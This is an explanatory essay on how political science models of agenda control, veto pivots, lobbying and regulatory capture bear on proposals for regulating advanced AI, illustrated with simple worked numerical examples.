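# What political science finds about agenda-setting, lobbying and regulatory capture, and how it constrains proposals for AI regulation

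## Idealised government and the assumptions behind proposals for AI rules

Political scientists and economists study agenda-setting, lobbying and regulatory capture to explain which rules governments make and whom those rules serve. Agenda-setting is the process that decides which problems and proposals a government considers. Lobbying is any organised attempt to influence officials through contact, information or help with their work. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Much of the research grew out of studies of older industries such as railways, trucking, airlines and banking. It now also applies to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, because legislators, companies and advocacy groups are proposing rules for it.

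People who propose AI rules usually explain what could go wrong with the technology and which rule would prevent it. They less often discuss the government that would have to pass and administer the rule. Instead, they tend to assume one of a few idealised models of government, often without noticing. These models are old, and their weaknesses are well known.

### The planner and the public interest

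The simplest model of government is the benevolent planner, which comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that asks which arrangements leave people best off. The planner is a single decision-maker who knows everyone's costs and benefits, wants the largest gain for society as a whole, and can put any decision into effect. Economists use this imaginary planner to work out what the best policy would be, for instance how high to set a tax on pollution. Writers go wrong when they assume that a real government will do what the planner would do.

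The public interest theory of regulation holds that the public demands the correction of inefficient or unfair markets, and that government supplies it. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Posner (1974) found two assumptions behind most thinking about economic policy between 1887, when Congress passed the first Interstate Commerce Act to regulate railways, and 1958. They were that markets are fragile and work badly if left alone, and that regulation costs next to nothing. If both are true, every regulation can be explained by the market flaw it corrects.

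If that were right, regulation should turn up mainly in industries with few competitors or with large side effects on outsiders. Posner reported that some fifteen years of research, mostly by economists, had found no such pattern. American governments were controlling prices or entry in trucking, taxis and airlines, though few specialists could identify anything about those markets that justified it. Defenders of the theory replied that legislators had founded the agencies for good purposes, but the agencies had then done their work badly. Posner answered with cases in which firms had wanted the regulation from the start. Railways supported the 1887 act because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and American Telephone and Telegraph pressed for state regulation because it wanted to end competition among telephone companies. He granted that such cases do not settle the matter,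 since other groups had backed the same laws.

He thought the theory more plausible with two additions. First, some of the tasks that legislators give agencies are close to impossible. For example, they told agencies to hold prices down to firms' costs when nobody had good instruments for measuring those costs. Second, legislatures cannot supervise everything they create. Passing a statute requires a bargain among hundreds of people, and bargaining gets much harder as the number of people grows, so a legislature cannot cope with more work by adding members. It delegates the work instead. Legislators create an agency when they care about a problem, but they supervise it less as other problems take their attention. Both points apply to AI. An agency ordered to certify models as safe can do so only if someone can measure safety, and the order will still be in force when the legislators who wrote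 it are busy with something else.

Posner's deeper complaint about the theory was that no one had explained how a shared idea of the public good becomes a statute, whereas economists can explain how people trading in their own interest produce an efficient result. A measure that benefits 51 percent of voters may harm the other 49 percent far more than it helps the majority, and Posner knew of no theory or evidence to suggest that the majority would vote it down. He considered two ways to repair the theory. Voters might have moral qualms about exploiting their fellow citizens, or the leaders of two dominant parties might be sheltered enough from competition to impose their own idea of the public interest. The second possibility would at least produce public-spirited policy, but its quality would depend on the politicians' judgement.

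Nobody may ever have held the theory in the form its critics attacked. Hantke-Domas (2003), in *The Public Interest Theory of Regulation*, argued that it may not exist as such, and that the critics' account of it resembles the ordinary case for regulation in welfare economics. If so, it would be a habit of thought that belongs to no school, which would make it harder to spot.

### The policy cycle

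The policy cycle is a model of procedure in which officials identify a problem, draw up options, choose one, carry it out and review the results, and the review starts the next round. One version in British government is called ROAMEF, for rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback.

Few people who study policy think the policy cycle describes how policy is made. In *What does policymaking look like?* (2023), a post on Public Policy Design, a British government blog, the political scientist Paul Cairney writes that most scholars use the cycle to teach what does not happen. Practitioners use it to sum up the steps they need to take, while accepting that no one makes policy this way, and governments publish it because it makes their work look orderly. Cairney argues that the stages do matter, but they need not come in order, the process need not lead to change, and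 policy comes from many centres with their own ways of working. Wyatt, in *Policy cycle models*, dates the growing rejection of the cycle to the mid-1980s but still finds it useful as guidance for managers.

The policy cycle does little harm as a list of things government should do, but it is risky as a forecast of what government will do. This is especially true of the review stage, because an author who admits that a rule for AI will soon be out of date can always add that the government will revise it.

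### The median voter

Duncan Black's median voter theorem comes closer to the mechanism that Posner missed, because it connects what voters want to what a majority chooses. The theorem places every policy on a line, say from no rules for AI developers at 0 to very strict rules at 10. Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite position, called an ideal point, and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. *The Median Voter Theorem*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Georgia, lists the conditions: an odd number of voters greater than two, alternatives on a single dimension, single-peaked preferences, and majority votes between two options at a time. Under those conditions, the ideal point of the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side, beats every alternative.

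To see the proof, suppose five legislators have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The legislators at 4, 8 and 9 will vote for 4 over anything lower, and those at 1, 3 and 4 will vote for it over anything higher. So 4 beats every alternative by at least three to two.

Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections. If two parties care only about winning, can bind themselves to their platforms and face well-informed voters, both will adopt the median voter's position. Larcinese, in *Majority Voting & Electoral Competition*, adds two less obvious conditions, that nobody abstains and that everyone votes for the option they like best rather than tactically. A teaching sheet from Claremont McKenna College lists the absence of lobbying among the theorem's unrealistic assumptions. Even when every condition holds, the theorem identifies only the policy that no majority would overturn, which can be a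 bad policy if the median voter is mistaken about AI.

Rules for AI don't meet the condition of a single dimension, because bills differ in strictness, in which firms they cover, in who enforces them and in whether they override state law. Suppose three legislators are choosing among three outcomes: a federal licence for AI developers, a light federal disclosure rule that overrides state laws, and no federal law. Adams wants strict rules and ranks the licence first, disclosure second and no law last. Baker wants a light national rule and ranks disclosure first, no law second and the licence last. Clark wants the states free to act and ranks no law first, the licence second and disclosure last, because it overrides state laws. The licence beats disclosure with the votes of Adams and Clark, disclosure beats no law with those of Adams and Baker, and no law beats the licence with those of Baker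 and Clark. Since each outcome loses to another, the majority has no single preferred outcome, and the result depends on the order of the votes and on who can stop the voting. With several dimensions, a majority winner exists only where one point is the median in every direction, which Larcinese calls a very restrictive requirement. Much then depends on agenda control, the formal power to decide which proposals reach a vote.

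### Demsetz's objection

It does not follow that governments should leave AI alone, and the best reason comes from an argument usually made against regulation. Kenneth Arrow had argued in a paper that private firms would invest too little in invention, and concluded that government or another non-profit body would need to finance it. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Demsetz replied that Arrow had examined only private firms, not the alternative he proposed. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this to a skating judge who gives the second contestant the prize after watching only the first.

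Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one. He wanted comparisons between arrangements that could exist, and he listed three fallacies that the nirvana approach is prone to.

- In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, the critic assumes that the untried alternative would work.
- In the fallacy of the free lunch, the critic calls an arrangement inefficient because it lacks something, without asking what that thing would cost to supply.
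- In the "people could be different" fallacy, the critic treats ordinary human traits, such as dislike of risk, as defects of one institution, when the same people would bring the same traits to any other.

Demsetz pointed out that politicians dislike risk too. He thought a better postal service was feasible, but it might have meant laying off postal workers, and politicians feared losing their seats. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints a passage in which he accepts an ideal as a standard, provided that one compares every practical alternative with it.

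This argument does not favour markets. Someone who lists the failings of real agencies and concludes that competition, lawsuits and company promises will be enough to govern AI has also examined only one of the alternatives. A chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, comes close to doing this. Arrow had complained that markets lacked "commodity options", contracts that deliver goods only if a specified event occurs. Demsetz asked readers to suppose that such contracts cost more to market than they were worth, in which case their absence would be no defect. The chapter leaves out that condition and calls their absence a market success.

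According to Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Demsetz himself made a one-sided comparison in a 1967 article. He dwelt on the cost of getting a community to regulate its common property but made no effort to estimate the cost of converting that property to private ownership. Drawing on the legal scholar Neil Komesar, Cole describes a cycle that such comparisons produce, in which market failures prompt government solutions, those solutions fail, and people call for the market again. Ronald Coase instead accepted that all the available arrangements are more or less failures and asked how each would work in practice. So evidence that agencies sometimes serve industry counts against an AI rule only when the rule's likely results are compared with those of the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing passes. For a new technology, that policy is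 often to have no specific rule.

### What a proposal for AI rules takes for granted

Most proposals for advanced AI draw on a short list of instruments.

- Licensing: a developer must obtain a permit, which the authorities can refuse or withdraw, before it trains or releases certain models.
- Disclosure and incident reporting: developers must publish or file information about their models and safety practices, and must notify the authorities when something goes wrong.
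- Outside evaluation: people independent of the developer test its models or audit its practices.
- Liability: courts can make a developer pay for harm that its models cause.
- Capability or compute thresholds: a rule applies only to models that can do certain things, or whose training took more than a set amount of computation.
- Preemption: federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

Whichever instrument an author prefers, the case for it typically rests on five assumptions about government.

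1. The problem gets attention. Legislators notice the risk and keep it in view long enough to act, although many other problems compete for their time.
2. The bill survives intact. What passes is close to what its designers had in mind, without exemptions or raised thresholds that leave it with little to do.
3. The agency is expert and independent. It can hire people who understand the models, and it need not take the companies' word for the facts.
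4. Someone updates the rule. As the technology changes, lawmakers or the agency change the definitions and thresholds to match.
5. The agency enforces the rule. It looks for breaches, finds them and penalises them, even when the offender is large and has good lawyers.

A proposal can fail if any one of these assumptions is wrong. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The figures are invented, and the chances are surely not independent (an expert agency is also more likely to enforce the rules), but a plan can look reasonable at every step and still be unlikely to work. The assumptions also matter more for some policy instruments than for others. Liability relies less on an agency and more on judges, while a compute threshold fixed in a statute depends heavily on lawmakers revisiting it.

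### The path of a rule

In the United States, a member of Congress introduces a bill, which goes to a committee of the House or the Senate. Most bills die there because the committee never acts on them. The rest may go to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. The House can take up a bill under a closed rule, which bars amendments, so members must choose between the committee's text and the status quo. According to the University of Georgia's slides, the median member of the floor has power under an open rule, and a closed rule shifts more of it to the committee. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by filibuster, refusing to let debate end, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Political scientists call the legislator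 or office-holder whose consent a bill needs under a given voting rule a pivot. One example is the sixtieth senator, whose position may be far from the median.

A statute often leaves much of the substance to an agency. Under a procedure called notice and comment, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Opponents can then sue, and judges may strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or justified its choice badly. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The fifty states also pass their own laws, which is why federal preemption matters so much to companies.

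The European Commission, the EU's executive, has almost the sole right to propose EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each work out amendments. The Council usually needs the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. Negotiators from the three institutions agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then vote on it. For many products, the law states only general requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail in committees that include company engineers. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. In the EU, as in the United States, much of what a rule requires is therefore decided after the legislature votes.

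### Influence and capture

Companies can take part in each of these steps, and commentators often confuse agenda-setting, lobbying and capture. Agenda-setting can happen without companies, as when an accident or a newspaper campaign puts a problem before a legislature. Lobbying is an activity, whether or not it succeeds, and charities and universities do it too. Capture is a result, so calling something capture is a much stronger claim.

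Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. If AI companies persuade a legislature to drop a reporting duty that would have brought serious accidents to light, that is capture. If they point out a drafting error that would have made a bill cover every university laboratory, and the legislature corrects it, their influence is not capture because the public benefits. If the reporting duty fails because the session ran out of time, the outcome is bad but is not capture, because industry influence did not cause it. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

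Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly. In their definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, capture means that regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so one bad rule would not qualify. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so one can ask how far industry has captured an agency and in which part of its work.

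The word "capture" also covers two opposite fears. Many commentators on AI are thinking of the economist George Stigler's theory, in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing, that keep new competitors out. The definition that Wei and colleagues use includes lobbying for weak rules or none. So one critic can warn of capture if a licensing bill passes, and another can do so if it fails. Showing that a company profits from a rule also doesn't prove capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that a regulation can benefit both an industry and the public, at least compared with no regulation, and that Stigler assumed the two conflict without establishing that they do.

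All of these definitions depend on the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should aim for. Their 17 interviews produced 14 different goals, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter has suggested taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts, if asked, have upheld. This gives a usable test for whether an agency has drifted from its mandate. The test is much less useful where industry helped write the statute, and it can't be applied where no statute exists.

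## Formal models of agendas, lobbying and capture

A formal model describes a small, invented government instead of an idealised one. The modeller decides who may propose a policy, who votes on it, and what each person wants and knows, then works out what each would do if they consistently pursued their own aims. The result is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Such models leave out almost everything about real legislatures, but readers can check every step of the reasoning.

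### The order of the votes

Three legislators, Adams, Baker and Clark, disagree over whether to adopt a federal licence, a light disclosure rule or no federal law, and the order of their votes decides the outcome even though each votes honestly. A chair who wants the licence starts with a vote between disclosure and no law. Disclosure wins, then loses to the licence. A chair who wants no law starts with a vote between the licence and disclosure. The licence wins, then loses to no law.

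In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such circles arise generally, not just in small examples. When policy has several dimensions, someone who controls the order of votes can usually reach any outcome through a series of majority votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to almost any set of voters whose preferences differ. The series can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than the one they started with.

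Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Three voters rank four policies, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: D, A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, D, A
- Voter 3: C, D, A, B

D is the status quo. The agenda setter, who does not vote, wants A, but all three voters prefer D to A. She can still get A through a series of three majority votes. She first proposes C, which beats D with the support of voters 2 and 3, then B, which beats C with the support of 1 and 2, and finally A, which beats B with the support of 1 and 3.

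McKelvey's voters treat each vote as the last. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead can restrain an agenda setter who must announce her whole sequence of proposals in advance. In the example, she can then get B at best. But in Ali and colleagues' model, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result, as a committee chair often can, and she gets A again, even when voters foresee everything.

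The proof works backwards from the third and final vote. If D is still in place, the setter will propose C and win. If C is in place, she will win with B, and if B is in place, she will win with A. So accepting C at the first vote leads to B and then to A. Rejecting it leaves D in place, and the two remaining votes then lead to C and then to B. The first vote is therefore a choice between A and B, and voters 1 and 3 prefer A. Everyone would rather keep D, but they cannot commit to refusing C at the end.

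The setter's power depends on two conditions, which a real chair can sometimes arrange. First, for every policy except her favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policy has three or more dimensions, and it also holds when she can add money for legislators' districts to the deal. Second, the number of votes must be limited, because the setter loses much of her power if the group can reopen the question forever. A chair who wants a particular AI rule therefore has reason to tie it to unrelated spending and to a deadline. Congress only partly fits the model, because its two chambers have different leaders and the president can veto bills they both pass.

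### The setter and the status quo

An agenda setter has power even when policy has a single dimension and she can make only one proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Her position is much like that of a House committee whose bill reaches the floor under a closed rule.

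In a simple example, policies range in strictness from 0 to 10. The status quo is at 2, the median legislator's ideal point is 4 and the setter's is 7. The median legislator prefers whichever policy is closer to 4 and votes yes when indifferent, so she will accept anything from 2 to 6. The setter proposes 6 and gets it, although a majority would have preferred 4. If the members could amend the bill, they would change it to 4.

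If the setter's ideal point is instead 1, she would like a weaker rule than the status quo of 2, but no majority will vote for one. Everything a majority would accept is further from 1 than the status quo is, so she proposes nothing. The rule stays at 2 even though a majority wants a stricter one, and nobody has voted on record against a stricter rule.

The setter who wants strict rules does better when the status quo is worse for the median legislator. With a status quo of 3 she can get only 5, but with a status quo of 1 she can get her ideal point of 7. Romer and Rosenthal, who had local spending in mind, give the example of a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. Voters will approve more spending if the old bridge is crumbling, because refusing would leave them with a worse bridge, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how big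 the new one should be.

Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon law, which let each school district raise a certain sum without a vote, tied to its spending in 1916. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had the worst fall-back if voters rejected the budget, so Romer and Rosenthal expected them to spend more than other districts, other things being equal. For the same reason, they doubted the value of "sunset" laws, under which programmes end unless Congress renews them. If Congress wants a programme to continue, the threat of losing it strengthens whoever drafts the renewal, and an AI statute with an expiry date would carry the same risk.

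In the model, the effect of an accident also depends on the agenda setter's position. Suppose an AI accident moves the median from 4 to 6 while the status quo stays at 2. The median will now accept anything from 2 to 10, so a setter at 7 gets 7 instead of 6. A setter at 1 still proposes nothing, so the law stays at 2.

State laws can lead the agenda setter to propose a federal bill she previously didn't want. If they raise the effective status quo to 5 while the median voter is at 4, a majority will accept anything from 3 to 5, and the setter, at 1, will propose a federal rule of 3 that overrides the state laws.

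All of this assumes that the setter knows exactly what the others will accept and faces no rival proposal. Rosenthal (1990) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A setter who is unsure of the median voter's position must choose between a weaker proposal that is more likely to pass and a stronger one that is more likely to be rejected.

### Pivots and gridlock

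The political scientist Keith Krehbiel left the powerful chair out of his model to isolate the effect of the voting rules. As Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describe it, the median legislator first either proposes a bill or leaves the status quo alone. A bill must then get past the filibuster pivot and the president's veto.

In a simple example, the status quo of no rule is at 0 on a scale of strictness, and the median senator's ideal point is 5. Counting from the strictest, the sixtieth senator, whose vote would end a filibuster, has an ideal point of 1. That senator will accept a bill only if it is at least as close to 1 as the status quo is, so it must fall between 0 and 2. The median senator therefore proposes 2, the strictest bill that can pass, although a majority wants something much stricter.

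Supporters of weaker rules need sixty votes too, so there is another pivot towards the strict end of the line. If that pivot is at 7, a status quo of 3 cannot change, because the senator at 1 will block anything stricter and the senator at 7 will block anything laxer. The same is true of every status quo between 1 and 7, a range political scientists call the gridlock interval. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* predicts that Congress will pass fewer laws when the interval widens, and Krehbiel tested the theory by counting major laws.

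A weak first law can get stuck there. The rule of 2 lies between 1 and 7, so once it passes, Congress cannot strengthen it until a pivot moves. Suppose an election then moves the filibuster pivot from 1 to 3. If the status quo were still 0, that senator would accept anything up to 6, and the median would get 5. With the rule of 2 in place, the senator accepts nothing stricter than 4. Supporters of strict rules gave up the chance of 5 later by accepting 2 early, though they had some regulation in the meantime.

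Technology can move a status quo without any vote. If developers find ways around a rule that began at 2, it may come to work like a rule at 0.5. With the pivot still at 1, Congress can then raise it only to 1.5. In this model, lawmakers may therefore be unable to restore an outdated rule to its original strength.

Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, found that gridlock should occur whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The parties' present position shows why. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, four short of the 60 needed to pass most bills. They could change the Senate's rules by a simple majority, but Independent Voter News notes in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that President Trump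 keeps his veto until January 2029 and that Democrats are 11 votes short of the 67 needed in the Senate to override it. In the numerical example, a president who wants no rule would veto any bill, so passing one would require the sixty-seventh senator's vote. If that senator is at 0.5, the strictest law that can pass is 1, with or without the filibuster.

Krehbiel's model has no parties, interest groups or side payments, and only one dimension. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins instead assume that the majority party's leaders control the floor. Such leaders can block a bill that sixty senators would support, as the setter at 1 did. Supporters of AI rules would therefore need to persuade the sixtieth senator if Krehbiel is right, and the party's leaders if Cox and McCubbins are.

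### Who organises

These models take legislators' wishes as given and leave out the companies and citizens who try to influence legislators. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson asked which of those groups would organise at all. His answer, as Dickinson summarises it in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), was that a thinly spread public lacks the motivation to compete with a regulated industry's narrow interests.

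Suppose a rule for AI costs five companies $200 million each and gives 100 million people benefits worth $20 each. The costs come to $1 billion and the benefits to $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That is worth $20 million to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for a $15 million campaign alone. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $2 to each person who benefits, or $200 million in total, twice what the opposing campaign is worth to the five companies combined. But each person gets the benefit whether or not she contributes, and nobody would notice one missing contribution, so few people will spend an evening responding to a public consultation for $2.

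Each company may also be tempted to let the others pay for lobbying, but five firms can monitor one another. Whether they agree on the rule matters more. If three of the five prefer it to a patchwork of state laws, the industry no longer lobbies as a single group.

Olson explained who is likely to organise, but not who wins. Groups for the broad public do exist, often because a foundation or a rich donor covers the cost, or because members get something that outsiders can't have. A politician may also take up a neglected cause to make her name. Olson's calculation gives a reason to expect an imbalance in lobbying, but researchers have to count lobbyists to find out whether there is one.

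### What lobbyists supply

An organised group needs something to offer legislators. Theorists have suggested that lobbyists supply money, information or labour, and each theory implies a different prediction about which legislators they will lobby.

In exchange models, interest groups trade campaign money for policy. In one version, called a menu auction, a group offers politicians a list of payments, with more money for the policies it prefers. The money should go to undecided legislators, since a group gains little by paying for a vote it would get anyway. But nobody can enforce the deal. A legislator can take the money and vote as she likes, and the group can break its promise after the vote, so theorists appeal to repeated dealings and reputation to explain why the two sides would keep their word.

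*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) collects facts that this account does not easily explain. Interest groups' political action committees gave most to legislators who already agreed with them, and the typical contribution was well under $1,000. A careful analysis by Thomas Stratmann implied that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with only about $180 in extra contributions. Legislators also gave time to charities and think tanks that had no money to contribute.

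Information models start from what the lobbyist knows. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much an official can learn from an expert who wants something different, when the expert can make any claim without penalty and the official can't check it. For example, a company might know how dangerous its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 10, while the agency knows only that every level is equally likely. The agency wants the strictness of the rule to equal the danger, but the company always wants a rule one point laxer than that.

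If the agency believed exact reports, the company would understate the danger by one point. The agency would learn to add a point, the company would then understate by two, and exact reports would soon carry no information. A vaguer report can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the company reveals only whether the danger is above or below 7. The agency then sets the rule at the average danger in that range, which is 3.5 after the mild report and 8.5 after the serious one. When the danger is exactly 7, the company wants a rule of 6, which is 2.5 points from either, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It prefers the laxer rule when the danger is below 7 and the stricter rule when the danger is above 7, so it has no reason to lie.

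The further apart the company's and the agency's aims are, the less the company can convey. If the company wanted a rule at least 2.5 points laxer than the agency did, the agency could learn nothing from it and would set the rule at 5 every time. Independent testing of AI models avoids this problem, as does any penalty that deters lying.

In information models of lobbying, lobbyists try to change legislators' minds, so they should spend most of their time with undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff describe a refinement by David Austen-Smith and John Wright, in which a group also visits wavering allies to counter what the other side has told them. Even in this version, the group has no reason to visit its firmest allies, but observers of Congress since the 1960s had reported that lobbyists mostly visited allies.

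Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists do legislators' work for them. They assumed that a legislator must put in effort to influence policy, cares about several issues, and never has enough time or staff for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply research, drafts of amendments, and information on how other members will vote. This help lets the legislator do more of what she already wanted to do.

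Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist then does ten hours of AI research for her. If she keeps dividing her time in the same proportions, she acts as though she had 110 hours, and 22 of them go to AI. The ten hours of help add only two hours of work on AI, because she moves eight of her own to other issues. In an office that spends 60 hours on AI, the same help adds six. Lobbyists should therefore help their strongest allies most. Their help adds even more when the legislator has to use her own staff to benefit from it, as when a lobbyist and an aide draft an amendment together. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. Committee leaders are especially good targets, because an hour of their work achieves more.

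For example, an AI company might oppose a reporting bill that one senator also opposes and another is undecided about. If lobbying is exchange, the company pays the undecided senator to change her vote. If it is persuasion, the company gives her evidence that changes her mind. If it is subsidy, the company drafts amendments for the senator who already opposes the bill, and he does more work on the bill but votes the same way. A researcher who looked only for changed votes would find no effect from the subsidy.

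Hall and Deardorff accepted that legislators sometimes change their minds. They offered their theory as an addition to theories of persuasion and exchange, though they thought the conditions for either were uncommon. Theorists have since built information models in which lobbyists also approach allies, so knowing whom lobbyists visited is no longer enough to choose between the theories. Researchers have to use statistical work and field experiments to test what happens after the visit.

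### Capture as a purchase

Stigler's 1971 article analyzes regulation in terms of supply and demand. Politicians supply it, and industries demand it, offering votes and money in return. Dickinson quotes Stigler's general conclusion that regulation is "acquired by the industry". Stigler reasoned that an established industry would rather have limits on entry than cash from the government, because cash attracts new firms that take a share of it. By Olson's logic, the industry offers politicians more than its customers do because each customer loses too little from higher prices to fight them.

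Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why a politician would not let a regulated industry charge as much as a monopolist, as it would if regulation simply went to the highest bidder. The politician wants support from both the industry and its customers, and each extra favour to the industry wins less support from it than the last and loses more among customers.

A simple example illustrates his argument. Suppose customers would buy 10 million units of a service if it were free, and each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by a million. The service costs nothing to produce, so a monopolist would charge $5 and make $25 million. Now suppose a politician sets the price. Because the industry is organised, she counts each dollar of its profit as worth two dollars of benefit to customers, where that benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Her best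 price is $3.33, at which the industry makes about $22.2 million. Raising it to $5 would lose her support, because it would add only $2.8 million in profit, which she counts as $5.6 million, and cost customers $9.7 million. Even if she gave profit triple weight, she would set the price at $4, below the monopoly price.

Peltzman's theory predicts partial capture, in which regulation favors an industry more than the public interest would justify but less than the industry would choose for itself. The theory also explains why governments regulate industries as competitive as trucking, which had puzzled Posner. Peltzman expected politicians to regulate industries that were either very competitive or close to monopoly, because there they could move prices furthest from market levels and win support from those who benefited.

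Partial capture is harder to detect than the sale of policy to the highest bidder. An AI agency may fine a company now and then while still giving the industry much of what it wants, or it may grant a company's request after weighing the public's interests properly. Observers could tell these cases apart only by comparing the agency's decisions with the rule that the public interest required.

### The regulator who hides what it knows

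Stigler's and Peltzman's accounts treat the politician and the regulator as a single actor. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole separated them in 1991, in a model with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows something about itself that the legislature doesn't, such as how cheaply it can operate, and the agency sometimes finds proof of it. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide it by reporting that it found nothing.

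A company will reward a regulator for withholding a damaging finding if her silence is worth enough to the company. Suppose an official at an AI agency finds a flaw in a company's model, and reporting it would delay the model's release and cost the company $100 million. Outright bribery is a crime, so the company has to reward her indirectly, for instance with the prospect of a well-paid job. If each dollar it spends this way is worth only ten cents to her, the most it can offer without losing money is worth $10 million to her.

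The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, but here the reward would have to match $10 million, which no government is likely to pay. Laffont and Tirole showed that the legislature can also reduce the developer's stake in what the agency reports. If every new model had to undergo a delay that cost its developer $60 million, and a reported flaw added only another $40 million, the most the official could gain from staying silent would fall to $4 million. The drawback is that developers of harmless models must wait as well. Fear of capture gives a legislature a reason to write blunter rules that depend less on the agency's judgement, even though the agency knows more than the legislature does.

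Laffont and Tirole also found that interest groups have more power when they benefit from keeping the legislature ignorant. A company that wants to hide a flaw needs only an official who stays silent, which leaves little evidence. It doesn't need to influence the agency when its results are good, because a truthful agency will publish them anyway.

### Barriers to entry and weakened rules

Two kinds of capture call for different remedies. Stigler's model describes entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that new competitors can't afford to meet. A company that buys an official's silence is seeking weakening capture, in which firms obtain rules that are too lax or keep existing rules from being enforced.

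Whether an established company supports licensing depends on how much profit it would otherwise lose to new competitors. Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $50 million a year and keeps out competitors who would take $80 million a year in profit from each established firm. Each established firm then gains $30 million a year and will support the licence even if it does nothing for safety. If new competitors would take only $20 million, each firm loses $30 million a year and will oppose it. A change in the market could therefore lead a company to switch from opposing licensing to supporting it without changing its views about risk.

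A company can pursue both barriers to entry and lax enforcement by asking for a licence that is costly to get and easy to keep. The remedies can conflict. Exempting small developers lowers the barrier to entry but does nothing about lax enforcement against large ones. More inspections make the rules harder to ignore, but they add fixed costs that a large firm can spread over more customers.

Dickinson argues that rules written for new technologies entrench established firms, and would rely mostly on general law on fraud, harm and contracts instead. Stigler's model gives some basis for the worry about entrenchment, but the worry also depends on a rule burdening small firms more than large ones. A duty that applies only to the very largest training runs may not do that. Olson's logic gives a reason to expect the organised side to do well, but that side may want strict rules, weak rules or none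 at all, so the logic doesn't support one kind of capture over the other. Determining whether AI companies seek rules that shut out rivals requires evidence about those companies.

### Lobbying and the decision to delegate

Older models usually dealt with either lobbying or a legislature's decision to hand power to an agency. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, review attempts to join the two and add one of their own. In their model, the industry wants no regulation, while Congress and the agency each want some. Congress passes a law that sets a default policy and limits how far the agency may depart from it. The agency then announces a draft rule, and the industry tries to weaken it through comments, lawsuits and other pressure. Applying this pressure uses the industry's resources, and the agency dislikes being subjected to it.

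Suppose that, on the 0 to 10 scale, the industry wants a rule of 0, Congress wants 4 and the agency wants 5, and that there are no unforeseen events. With suitable figures for the cost of pressure on each side, the agency publishes a draft rule of 8, higher than it wants, because it expects to lose some ground. The industry then lobbies the rule down by 4 points, to 4.

That result is what Congress wanted. An agency that shared Congress's ideal point of 4 would have ended up at 3. Groll and O'Halloran conclude that Congress should choose an agency somewhat tougher than itself to offset the effect of lobbying. The example also shows that a record of lobbying can mislead. An observer who compared the draft with the final rule would see that industry had cut its strictness in half and might call that capture, even though Congress got the rule it wanted.

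Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss the industry's influence because they see no lobbying. If pressure costs the industry little and hurts the agency enough, the agency proposes no regulation from the start. The industry then has no need to lobby, and a researcher counting meetings and comments would find none. Groll and O'Halloran suggest defining a captured agency as one that gives in to the threat of lobbying alone.

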